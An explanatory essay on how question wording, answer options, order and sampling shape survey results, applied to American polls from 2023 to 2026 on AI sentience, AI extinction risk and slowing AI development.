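# How question design distorts surveys of public and expert opinion on AI sentience and AI risk

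## How the wording of a question changes the answers

Much of what we know about public and expert opinion on AI comes from surveys, including what people think about whether any AI system is sentient (roughly, able to feel things) and whether AI could drive humanity extinct. Nobody can yet settle either question by observation. Newspapers and campaigners quote the survey results as single numbers, but each number depends on who was asked and how the question was worded. Since the 1940s, survey researchers have run experiments in which a small change in wording moved the answers by twenty percentage points or more.

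The headline figures from surveys about AI are hard to reconcile. About one in six Americans told the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, that some AI is already sentient. In another survey, about two-thirds of respondents thought ChatGPT was at least somewhat conscious. Most Americans tell pollsters they fear AI could end humanity, while AI researchers typically put the chance of extinction at 5%.

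None of these is a direct contradiction. A person can deny that any AI is sentient and still rate ChatGPT slightly above zero on a scale of consciousness, and someone who puts the risk at 5% can truthfully say that AI *could* end humanity. So some of the gap exists because the pollsters asked about different things. But some of it may be a framing effect, a shift in answers caused by a change in wording or format that should not matter to the substance. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how people answer survey questions.

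### From question to answer

The psychologists Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski, in *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), divided answering a question into four steps. The respondent interprets the question, recalls relevant information, forms a judgement from it, and fits that judgement to one of the available answers. Tourangeau and Rasinski had proposed much the same sequence for attitude questions in 1988. The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman, in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), explain that features of the interview can affect every step, so the questionnaire can readily affect what newspapers report as public opinion.

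A survey might ask, "Is any AI that exists today sentient? Yes, no, or not sure." Respondents first have to decide what "sentient" means, and one may read it as "able to suffer" while another reads it as "very clever". Next they recall whatever seems relevant, which may be a film for one person and a chatbot that got a recipe wrong for another. Third, they form a leaning from these memories. Finally, they have to fit that leaning to one of the options. Someone who thinks "probably not, but who knows" has to choose "no" or "not sure", though "probably not" would have fit better if the survey had offered it. Two people with the same view of machines can diverge at any of these four steps.

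Answering carefully takes effort, and respondents get little in return. Jon Krosnick, a social psychologist, argued in 1991 that many people therefore satisfice, meaning that they give the first acceptable answer instead of working out an accurate one. In the mild form, they go through all four steps but search their memory only partially and judge hastily. In the strong form, they skip recall and judgement and look for an answer that will seem acceptable. They may choose the first reasonable option on the list, agree with whatever statement the interviewer reads out, endorse the status quo, give every item in a grid the same rating, or say "don't know". Krosnick expected satisficing to be more common when a question is hard, when the respondent has less practice at this kind of thinking, and when the respondent cares little about the result.

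### The split-ballot experiments

Researchers measure the effect of wording with a split-ballot experiment. They write two versions of a question, give each to a random half of the sample, and compare the answers. Because the halves are random, they should hold the same opinions, and a gap too large for chance must come from the wording. Interviewers can alternate the versions or flip a coin, as CBS News explains in an account of the most famous case. Modern pollsters can also assign versions by the last digit of a phone number or by computer.

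In a famous 1941 experiment, Donald Rugg had interviewers ask some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. The two questions seem to ask the same thing, but CBS News reports that 75% would "not allow" the speeches and only 54% would "forbid" them. Rugg's explanation, reproduced in Macmillan's textbook exercise *It Depends How You Ask*, was that the word "forbid" makes people notice the threat to civil liberties, which fewer of them want to support. If he was right, the respondents weren't being careless, and the 21-point gap measures the effect of the word's connotations.

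Agree-disagree items, which present a statement and ask how far the respondent agrees with it, have a different weakness. Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) demonstrated this by splitting respondents at random into two groups. One group was given the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and the other was given the statement that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. Majorities agreed with both. If everyone had answered on the content, the shares agreeing with the two statements could have added up to no more than 100%, so some of those who agreed would have agreed with either. Satisficing can explain this, since agreeing takes the least effort, and so can politeness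 towards an interviewer who has just read the statement aloud.

The order of the answers can also matter. According to Krosnick, people who are satisficing choose the first option that seems good enough, so early options gain when people read the list themselves. When an interviewer reads the list aloud, the last options are freshest in memory and tend to have the advantage. A list also suggests answers that people might not have thought of themselves. Schuman and Presser asked what is the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. According to the online textbook page *Other Problems with Polls*, 61.5% picked "to think for themselves" when it was on a printed list, but 4.6% mentioned it when they had to come up with their own answers. Neither figure is clearly the true one, because people who chose it from the list may well have meant it, and those who answered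 unaided may not have thought of it or may have said something similar that was put in another category.

Earlier questions can also change the answers to later ones. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman recount, 37% of Americans in one half of the sample were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. The other half answered the same question after being asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most favoured, and 73% of them were willing to admit the communists. Many people evidently found it hard to refuse the other side a right they had just claimed for their own.

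These results became classics because they are large. Many rewordings have little or no effect, and textbooks omit them, so it would be a mistake to discount every poll by 21 or 36 points. The experiments show that effects this large occur even when ordinary people answer questions in plain English, and that a reader who sees only one version of a question cannot tell whether its wording has had such an effect.

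### Answers from people who have no opinion

The examples so far involve respondents who already had an opinion for the wording to influence, but many respondents have none. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who had no opinion on the matter before being asked. The argument that such answers are common goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964).

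Converse used data from a panel survey, which interviewed the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side two years later, compared with the ten expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. One possible explanation is that six of the twenty had firm opinions and the other fourteen tossed a coin at each interview. On average, seven of those fourteen would give the same answer twice by chance, for a total of thirteen.

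Converse proposed essentially this model, in which a hard core of people had fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random. He could test it by checking how well people's earlier answers predicted their answers in 1960. If people were changing their minds gradually, their 1956 answers should predict their 1960 answers less well than their 1958 answers did, because more time had passed. If the changes were random, the extra two years should make no difference. The 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers as well as the 1958 answers did.

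The model fit best, almost perfectly, on a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Converse estimated that under 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. Real opinions are hard to identify by their consistency, because someone who answers by tossing a coin will give the same answer in three interviews one time in four. If 20 people in a hundred had real opinions and the other 80 tossed coins, about 20 of the coin-tossers would give the same answer all three times, as many as the people with real opinions.

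Other questions fitted less well, and Converse allowed for a small group who had sincerely changed sides. Still, the people who answered as if tossing a coin had first been offered the chance to say they had no opinion. Tom Smith's review of this research, *Nonattitudes* (1981), quotes the original questionnaires, in which interviewers told people that nobody expected them to have an opinion about everything, and then asked whether they had one on the item at hand. This is a filter question, a question or answer option that lets people say they have no opinion before or instead of giving one.

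A more direct way to catch non-attitudes is to ask about something that does not exist. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the area about a fictitious Public Affairs Act, and 33% took a side, as Smith reports. Schuman and Presser used two real bills so obscure that almost nobody could have known of them, and between 26% and 31% of a national sample offered opinions. The polling company YouGov later repeated the exercise in Britain with a Public Affairs Act of its own. There 18% had a view, Jonathan Jones wrote in *The Spectator*, and men were twice as likely as women to have one. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, likewise found a significant minority of the British public willing to judge policy issues that the researchers had invented. (A much higher figure circulates, the 70% who supposedly had an opinion on a "Metallic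 Metals Act" in 1947. It comes from a magazine article that did not describe its sample, and Schuman and Presser, who could find no records of the study, treated it as an anecdote.)

Some of these respondents were probably answering at random, but Smith's review suggests that many were guessing sensibly. One of Schuman and Presser's bills was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Respondents who had never heard of it seem to have assumed from the name that it would curb inflation, and supported it for that reason. Their answers therefore measure their attitude to inflation rather than to the bill. The usual checks for random answering would not catch this, because the answers would look consistent over time and correlate with answers to other economic questions. A person who has never considered whether an AI could be sentient can likewise answer from a general feeling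 about technology, or about the companies that sell it.

People also give opinions on questions containing terms they cannot define. Smith describes a 1956 study of adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, in which between 14% and 47% of those who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it. A 1978 Gallup poll found that 96% of Americans had a view on how important a balanced federal budget was, though a quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced and only 3% knew roughly how large the deficit was. Those who called a balanced budget very important were less likely to know that the budget was out of balance (65%) than those who called it unimportant (85%). People's willingness to answer a question therefore does not show how much they have thought about it. But a person can reasonably favour balanced budgets without knowing this year's figures, just as a person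 can worry about AI without knowing how a neural network works.

Filters reveal some of this. When Schuman and Presser added an explicit "don't know" option, the share choosing it typically rose by 20 to 25 percentage points. In 1978 the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of Americans, tried the same thing with a question about how liberal or conservative people considered themselves. The share answering "don't know" was 4.7% when the question didn't mention that option and 22.4% when it did. Even on a question about themselves, nearly a fifth of the people who would otherwise have placed themselves on the scale chose "don't know" when it was offered.

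The version with the filter is not necessarily the right one, because "don't know" covers both people with no opinion and people torn between two. In a national survey on wind energy in the 1970s, interviewers judged that 45% of the people who answered "don't know" were torn between the alternatives. From the national election surveys of 1956 and 1960, Smith concluded that such ambivalent people may make up a third to a half of those who decline to take a side. Other studies he cites, of union members, American students and Taiwanese women, found shares between 50% and about 80%. A filter removes some of these ambivalent people along with those who would otherwise guess, so it loses useful information on a subject like machine consciousness, where many philosophers would say they are torn.

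### What the margin of error leaves out

News reports of a poll usually carry one warning about accuracy, the margin of error. It describes sampling error, the luck of the draw that comes from asking some people instead of everyone. For a random sample of *n* people and a true share *p*, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and it is widest when opinion divides evenly. With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 1,000 it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or about 0.031. If a pollster drew such samples again and again and put the identical question to each, then 95 times in 100 the result would fall within 3.1 points of what the whole population would have said.

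A poll's margin of error estimates how far its result may be from what the whole population would have said to the same question. It doesn't include measurement error, which is the gap between the answers people give and what the pollster meant to measure. Rugg's two wordings, "forbid" and "not allow", produced results 21 points apart, nearly seven times the margin of error for a poll of 1,000. A sample of 10,000 would shrink that margin to about one point but wouldn't reduce the 21-point gap.

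Sampling error also limits what split-ballot experiments can detect. If 500 people see one wording and another 500 see a second, chance can produce a gap of up to about 6 points between the groups, so a wording effect of 3 or 4 points will usually go undetected. When a pollster reports no significant difference between two wordings, the effect may be zero or as large as the published margin of error.

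The margin of error does not cover every source of error. Its formula assumes a random sample, but many surveys on AI draw on an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, usually for payment. Even a random sample can suffer from non-response bias if those who answer differ in opinion from those who do not, a particular worry with surveys of busy experts. These errors in who answers add to any errors in how people answer.

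### Is there an opinion behind the answer?

One wording may yield 75% and another 54%. Researchers have disagreed for sixty years about whether it makes sense to ask which figure is closer to what people really think.

Converse's critics blamed the questions for the unstable answers. Christopher Achen reanalysed the same panel in 1975 and concluded that "Measurement error is primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents" (quoted in Smith). On this view, nearly everybody has a stable attitude, but vague survey language makes it hard to report. Someone who sits between two options may pick one this year and the other two years later without having changed their mind. The remedy would be to ask better questions, and more of them so that the errors cancel out.

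Converse argued that question wording alone could not explain why some people's answers wavered. He picked out people who had raised a subject on their own elsewhere in the interview, and found that their answers to the standard question on it were much steadier than other people's, even though the wording was the same for everyone. Their answers were nearly as steady as Americans' reports of which party they belong to. He added that members of Congress would probably hold their positions in eighteen cases out of twenty. Smith points out that this claim is weaker, because Converse had never interviewed the politicians twice and was inferring their steadiness from other evidence. Smith took a middle position. He found good support for the idea that many answers hide the lack of an opinion, but doubted that people divide cleanly into those who have one and those who do not.

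Zaller and Feldman rejected an assumption that both sides shared, that a person with an opinion has only one. They proposed three axioms instead. First, most people hold conflicting considerations, or reasons for favouring one side or the other, on most issues. Second, which considerations come to mind is partly chance, but people are more likely to think of those they have thought about recently, including any that an earlier question brought up. Third, people answer by averaging the considerations that have come to mind, and someone in a hurry may have thought of only one.

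Zaller and Feldman tested the idea with a two-wave survey in 1987, which interviewed 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June. In May, one respondent, a teacher, argued forcefully for more government spending because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted spending cut because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. In Zaller and Feldman's view, the teacher held both opinions all along, and a different one came to mind each time. Converse would have to class the teacher as having no opinion, which seems absurd, and someone who believes in true attitudes would have to call one of the two answers a mistake.

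The wider evidence in Zaller and Feldman's survey supports this view but does not settle it. Interviewers asked half the respondents what had gone through their minds just after they answered, and asked the other half to talk through the issue before answering. In the first group, 36% to 48% showed some sign of conflict, depending on the issue. About three-quarters did in the second group, which had more time to think. The thoughts people expressed also correlated with their answers, at an average of about 0.7 for thoughts reported afterwards and 0.4 for thoughts voiced beforehand. The higher figure may be inflated, since people can produce reasons to match an answer they have just given. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the difference between the two figures to coding errors, and they acknowledge that the correlations do not prove that the thoughts caused the answers.

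Their theory has one advantage over its rivals in explaining wording effects. Random answers, and random errors around a true attitude, should scatter in both directions, so they don't explain why half a sample would shift by 36 points towards admitting communist reporters. The theory predicts such a shift if the earlier question put fairness at the top of people's minds. But if the theory is right, there may be no single correct figure for a poll to find. A poll would then measure opinion when certain thoughts are uppermost, and two well-made polls could disagree without either being mistaken.

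### Why AI is a hard case

Opinions on AI sentience and extinction risk have most of the features that went with unstable answers in Converse's panel. Answers there were steadiest on subjects close to home, such as jobs, and on visible social groups. They were less steady on foreign aid, and least steady on the proper roles of government and private business in housing and power. Converse thought many citizens had never considered that last issue before the interviewer raised it and would not consider it again until the next interview. Whether a computer program has subjective experience is surely further from daily life than who should run the power stations. Using a chatbot every day does not change this much, because people can do so for years without deciding what would count as sentience.

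Specialists define "sentient", "conscious" and "subjective experience" in different ways. If a pollster leaves these terms undefined, each respondent has to supply a definition, but defining them requires the pollster to choose among rival theories. The meaning of "extinction" is clear enough, but a question about its likelihood asks respondents to judge something that has never happened to humanity, often on a percentage scale that they do not use for anything else.

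Respondents also have nothing to check their answers against. People who misstate their rent could look it up, and people who misjudge an election later learn the result. People who say "yes, some AI is sentient" will not be corrected, so they have no memory of being right or wrong to steady their next answer. Of the four steps, recall is therefore of little help, and respondents rely on whatever the questionnaire has just supplied when they form a judgement.

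There is good reason to expect large wording effects, but the direct evidence for them is thinner than one might expect. Researchers long assumed that wording most affects people with little education or interest in a subject. Smith reports that when Schuman and Presser tested this, the effects were more often than not about the same size for everyone. There were exceptions in the expected direction. For example, adding an explicit counter-argument to a question swayed less educated people more. Smith also notes that people who are purely guessing cannot be swayed at all, because their answers do not depend on the questions. The people most open to influence would be those who understand the question, have no settled view, and form one on the spot. On AI, that may describe many people, including well-informed ones.

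Zaller and Feldman likewise take the later research to show that seemingly irrelevant features of a survey affect respondents of all kinds, not only the unsophisticated. Measuring how much wording changes answers about AI therefore requires experiments on those questions, because the subject's unfamiliarity is not enough to predict the effect. Technical knowledge may not protect against it either, since an AI researcher may know a great deal about training neural networks and still have no ready-made figure for the probability of human extinction when asked for one in a survey.

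## American polls of autumn 2026 on whether AI could end humanity

Pollsters surveyed Americans about the dangers of AI at least five times in September 2026. The subject was in the news all month. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, had called for slower development of advanced AI, while President Trump had dismissed warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. Five polls in one month make it easier than usual to see how different questions lead to different headlines, although respondents were not randomly assigned to questions as they would be in a split-ballot experiment.

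Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News published *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) on 18 September. YouGov began a four-day poll for *The Economist* the same day and reported the results in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone on 24–28 September. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the results. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September.

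| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
| CBS News | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most people worry about it |
| YouGov | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans |
| AP-NORC | The pace of AI development in the US | 64% say too quickly |
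| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% are very or somewhat concerned |

Only the Politico and Quinnipiac results in the table concern the end of humanity. An AI model could harm people on its own without ending humanity, for example by emptying their bank accounts, and people who find the pace too fast may have something other than extinction in mind. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, the Associated Press's report on the AP-NORC poll, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) quote a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry is losing work to self-driving trucks. A teacher in Utah worried about children. A 62-year-old woman in New Mexico feared that AI would make people lazy and cause them to lose personal connections, but told the reporters that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

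### Where the majorities come from

Politico's respondents rated the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Of all those questioned, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% called it "significant" and 26% called it moderate. These add up to 63%, which The Express Tribune rounded up to "about two-thirds". Leaving out the moderate answers lowers the figure to 37%, a drop of 26 points, which is about twelve times the poll's margin of error of 2.2 points.

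An editor could truthfully report that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. By coincidence, the editor could also report that 63% do not call the risk significant, counting anyone who gave no answer. Both majorities depend on the people who answered "moderate", and their answer is the hardest to interpret. Someone who puts the chance at 5% might well call that moderate, though it is an enormous chance of everyone dying. "Moderate" is also a comfortable choice for a person who has no view and is satisficing.

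The labels also mix two scales, since "almost certain" describes a probability while "significant" and "moderate" describe the size of a risk. People often call a risk significant because the outcome would be terrible, even when they think it unlikely, so the 37% are not all predicting that AI will destroy humanity. The technology site Futurism nevertheless ran the much stronger headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). That majority depends on the 26% who called the risk moderate, and someone terrified seems unlikely to choose that word.

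The Quinnipiac figure of 73% similarly combines the 38% who were very concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. The share who were very concerned is close to Politico's 37%, but this is not enough to conclude that a little over a third of Americans are seriously alarmed. Quinnipiac measured worry and Politico measured perceived risk, so the two groups might overlap less than the similar percentages suggest.

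Two polls from spring 2026 suggest that "somewhat concerned" can include people with only slight worries about AI. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reported that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI in general, 38% very and 42% somewhat. Days later, YouGov (2026) showed 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and asked them to tick all that applied, and 47% ticked "concerned". The pollsters reach people in different ways, and "advances in AI" is not quite the same as "AI", but the answer format probably explains much of the 33-point gap. A person with a slight worry has to choose between "somewhat concerned" and "not so concerned" on Quinnipiac's scale, but on YouGov's list can tick "cautious", as 54% of respondents did, and leave "concerned" blank.

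Quinnipiac's two polls also leave it unclear what the question on human survival measured. In March, 38% of respondents were very concerned about AI in general, and in September, 38% were very concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. Perhaps the same people held both specific opinions. But some respondents may have reported their general feeling about AI both times, much as people told Schuman and Presser what they thought of inflation when asked about an obscure banking bill. Only a split-ballot experiment with the two questions could tell these explanations apart.

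YouGov's September result counts only people who called the risks of AI "very serious". The national figure must lie between the Republicans' 29% and the Democrats' 53%, so it may well fall short of a majority. This does not contradict the Politico and Quinnipiac results, because both included the next category down, which would have raised YouGov's figure too. YouGov also asked about the risks of AI in general, which include lost jobs and false information as well as extinction.

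### Possible, likely and worrying

People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, so someone who puts the chance of AI ending humanity at one in a thousand can truthfully answer "very concerned". Quinnipiac's question makes concern particularly easy to express because it refers to a threat that future systems "could potentially" pose. A respondent may also think that AI will probably end humanity in a few thousand years and feel no concern at all.

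In April 2023, a YouGov survey asked the same 1,000 people about the possibility and likelihood of AI causing the end of the human race, and about their concern, so the date and the choice of respondents cannot explain the differences between the answers. Of those surveyed, 10% thought it impossible, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned, including 18% who were very concerned. The same survey could have produced headlines that nine in ten Americans do not rule out extinction by AI, that fewer than half think it likely, or that fewer than one in five are very worried.

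The totals for likelihood and concern were almost equal for AI but far apart for some other threats. For example, 62% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about one. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have thought it likely without being concerned, perhaps because they trusted God's judgement or expected it long after their own deaths. Pollsters who want to know whether people expect AI to end humanity should ask how likely they think it is, not whether they are concerned, even if the two totals are sometimes the same.

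A more recent poll, by the online magazine *The Argument*, asked 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 about the likelihood that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought it likely. The 25% in the title leaves out those who also named AI as one of their top two issues. The title understates the result by replacing "likely" with "could", since many more people would presumably accept that AI could end humanity than would call it likely. The 27% is far below the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned, but the different questions are a more obvious explanation than a change of mind over the summer.

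A condition in the question can raise the number again. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans think it very likely that such AI will cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". A respondent could agree and still expect developers to put the safeguards in place. Significant harm is also much less severe than extinction. None of these verbal answers can be converted into a probability, and surveys that ask for a percentage have other problems.

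The question on human survival also did not specify how AI might threaten humanity. When another question in the same poll asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without a person directing each step). So the 73% probably includes many people who were thinking of terrorists or hostile governments using AI. Quinnipiac's figure therefore does not measure the share of Americans who fear that AI will escape human control.

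### When "don't know" is not on the list

Quinnipiac's four levels of concern about whether AI might threaten human survival add up to 98%, which leaves 2% who gave no opinion. In the same poll, 13% gave no opinion on whether AI would do more harm or more good in their daily lives, and 12% gave none on whether humans or autonomous agents were the bigger worry, though both questions seem easier. People know more about their daily lives than about the survival of the species, but comparing harm with good calls for a judgement, whereas almost anyone can say how worried they feel. The 2% reflects how easy the question was to answer, and is weak evidence of how many people had thought about the subject.

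Not offering "don't know" also helps Quinnipiac keep the number of such answers small. In its March questions on AI, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) listed the levels of concern without "don't know", though it had a column for people who said it anyway. Other pollsters also keep the number small. In February, AP-NORC (2026) recorded 2% who didn't know on questions about US relations with Canada and Russia. In May, CBS News (2026) published several yes-or-no questions about AI companies, and the answers to each add up to 100%. For example, 78% thought the companies were trying to replace human workers and 22% thought they were not.

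If an explicit "don't know" option had drawn 22% of Quinnipiac's respondents, in line with Schuman and Presser's experiments, and had drawn them proportionally from every level of concern, the 73% would have fallen to about 57% and the 38% to about 29%. Most respondents would still have been concerned. But a comparison between two other polls suggests that the option might not draw proportionally from every level.

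Pew Research Center and AP-NORC asked different versions of the question about AI's pace. In February 2026, Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) offered "not sure" as an option, and 16% chose it. In September, 99% of the sample chose one of AP-NORC's three answers.

| Answer | Pew Research Center, February | AP-NORC, September |
|---|---|---|
| Too quickly | 63% | 64% |
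| About the right pace | 19% | 27% |
| Too slowly | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | not among the reported answers |

If Pew's unsure respondents had resembled everyone else, removing the "not sure" option should have raised "too quickly" from 63% to about 75%. It was 64% in the AP-NORC poll, and the other two answers were together higher by nearly as much as Pew's "not sure" share. Perhaps people without a firm view tend to say the pace is about right when they have to choose, which would fit evidence that satisficing respondents tend to endorse the status quo. The surveys were seven months apart, so a shift in opinion may have offset the effect of removing the option. Still, the share who think AI is moving too fast does not seem to depend on whether "not sure" is offered.

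### Too fast, slower, or paused

People can think AI is developing too quickly without favoring any particular policy. When pollsters asked what should happen next, support for restraint depended heavily on the alternatives they offered.

Politico offered two positions, each combining a policy with a reason. According to The Express Tribune, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The remaining 21% took neither side. Neither position fit people who wanted a pause but thought that AI was not yet good enough, or people who wanted development to continue more slowly.

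Quinnipiac offered respondents four positions on what American AI companies should do and asked which came closest to their thinking. About 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The other 23% chose one of the remaining two positions or had no opinion. CBS News likewise summarized its poll as showing that Americans want "to slow development but not stop it".

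The gap between 48% support for a pause in Politico's poll and 30% support for a stop in Quinnipiac's may partly reflect many people who would like AI to slow down, some of whom choose a pause when the only alternative is full speed. The wording may also matter, because "stop" sounds more final than "pause", even though the halt in Quinnipiac's option would last only until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety. With four options, anyone reporting the results must again decide which answers to group together. A supporter of restraint can report that 77% want AI companies to stop or slow down, while an opponent can report that 70% did not choose to stop.

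An older poll shows how lopsided a result can become when one of the two options is to be careful, which sounds sensible by definition. In December 2025, Fox News reported that 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI to manage the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The question also doesn't specify how much slower a careful approach would be, so the 8 in 10 include both voters who want a six-month pause and voters who want a bit more testing.

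Quinnipiac's question about safety standards is more informative because it mentions a drawback. The pollster asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Mentioning the delay should, if anything, have reduced support, but 86% were in favour and 9% were against. This suggests that majorities for slowing down are not simply the result of leaving the drawback out of the question, though it does not show that people would accept any particular delay, such as waiting five more years for a medical treatment.

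### Differences in date, mode and sample

The 10-point gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and Politico's 63% does not measure the effect of wording alone, because the polls also differed in when they took place, how they reached people, and which people they reached. Any of these differences could have widened or narrowed the gap.

The AP-NORC Center uses AmeriSpeak, a panel of people whom NORC recruits by random sampling, and interviews some of them by telephone. It also weights the respondents to resemble the country, counting people from under-represented groups for more. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes weighting to census data and to how people voted in 2024. YouGov uses an opt-in panel. For its 2023 survey, it drew a random sample of Americans from a census survey and then looked for panel members who resembled them. CBS News worked with YouGov to poll 2,064 adults on AI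 in May, and weighted the answers by gender, age, race and education. Quinnipiac usually has live interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers, as it did in July (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If people who sign up for online surveys are also more likely to use chatbots, an online poll could overstate concern even after weighting by age and education. Interviewing by telephone may have lowered Quinnipiac's figure for concern, because "not concerned at all" comes last on its scale and people tend to choose the last option more often when the options are read aloud.

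The published margins of error are not directly comparable, and the Politico poll looks more precise mainly because of how Public First calculated its margin. Public First's 2.2 points for 2,064 people matches the simple formula, which ignores weighting. AP-NORC interviewed slightly more people but published a margin of 2.9 points, where the formula would give 2.1. It probably allowed for the uncertainty added by weighting. Quinnipiac explicitly did so in July, when it published a margin of 4.1 points for 963 voters instead of the formula's 3.2.

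The news also changed between the first interviews and the last. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". According to The Express Tribune, about half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction genuinely believed it, while 26% thought it was marketing. Many people would therefore have had a recent warning in mind that they considered sincere. On Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers, a recent headline can, under those conditions, change what people say without changing much else about their views.

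Some results barely moved, however. When Quinnipiac asked again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, 53% said more harm, little changed from March. In AP-NORC's poll, 64% answered "too quickly", one point above Pew's figure from February. YouGov judged in September that concerns were "rising quickly". These findings could all be right if general unease about AI had already levelled off while alarm about its most serious risks was still growing. Testing that would require repeating one extinction question every few weeks, with the same wording and method.

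### YouGov's second attempt in 2023

The comparisons so far suggest that wording matters a good deal. But the best evidence that concern about extinction does not depend on every detail of a questionnaire comes from 2023, when YouGov redesigned its survey in response to criticism.

In early April of that year, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Some 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all. Respondents had first answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another about an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause in some AI development, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics on social media and in the press objected to the survey. An obvious worry was that reading about "profound risks"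 just beforehand might have made respondents more likely to say they were concerned about human extinction.

YouGov changed several things at once for a second survey of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about the pause to after the questions on extinction. It first asked how likely humanity was to end, from any cause, within ten, a hundred, a thousand or a million years. It then asked about nine possible causes, including AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and an alien invasion. People could now answer that it was impossible for AI to end the human race, and YouGov put the question about concern only to those who did not give that answer.

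After all these changes, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again 46% in total. YouGov notes that another company, Conjointly, asked the same question and got similar results. These results are strong evidence against the idea that the earlier questions had frightened people into expressing concern. If mentioning the open letter had added 10 or 15 points to the first result, the second should have been clearly lower, unless another change had offset the drop.

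The changes may have offset each other, since YouGov did not test them one at a time. Moving the question about the pause may have lowered concern, while opening with several questions about the end of humanity may have raised it. The second sample was also too small to detect a shift of 2 or 3 points reliably. Both versions asked people how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race", so the comparison could show the effect of the question's context but not of its central wording.

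The new "impossible" option was also a limited safeguard, because people who call extinction by AI impossible already have a strong opinion. Without the option, the 10% who chose it would mostly have said they were not concerned, so removing them from the follow-up question should hardly have changed the share who were concerned. People who had never thought about extinction by AI could still answer "somewhat concerned".

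AI ranked fifth on the list of nine threats, with 46% of Americans at least somewhat concerned about it ending humanity. Nuclear weapons and a world war each concerned 66%, pandemics 53% and climate change 52%. Fewer people were concerned about an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%) or an alien invasion (a quarter). One in ten were concerned about all nine threats. Some of them may be anxious by temperament, and some may have given every item the same rating, as satisficing respondents do. Either way, part of the concern about AI comes from people who would express concern about almost any threat a pollster named.

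Naming a threat seems to create some concern by itself. Before listing any causes, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned, compared with 46% for AI and 66% for nuclear weapons. Yet anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end humanity ought to worry about the end of humanity. YouGov compared this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. Similarly, when YouGov asked in March 2026 about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, 41% were concerned, fewer than had been concerned about AI alone three years earlier.

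The second survey included a split-ballot experiment on the pause. YouGov randomly showed each respondent a bare question about a six-month pause, the original question with the technology leaders' letter, or a third version that added critics who said the letter overstated the risks. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, and opposition was 22%, 19% and 20%. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect among the versions it tested. But each version went to only about 333 people, so chance alone could produce a difference of about 7 points between any two. The experiment can rule out an effect of the size Rugg found with "forbid" and "not allow", but it could easily have missed one of 5 points.

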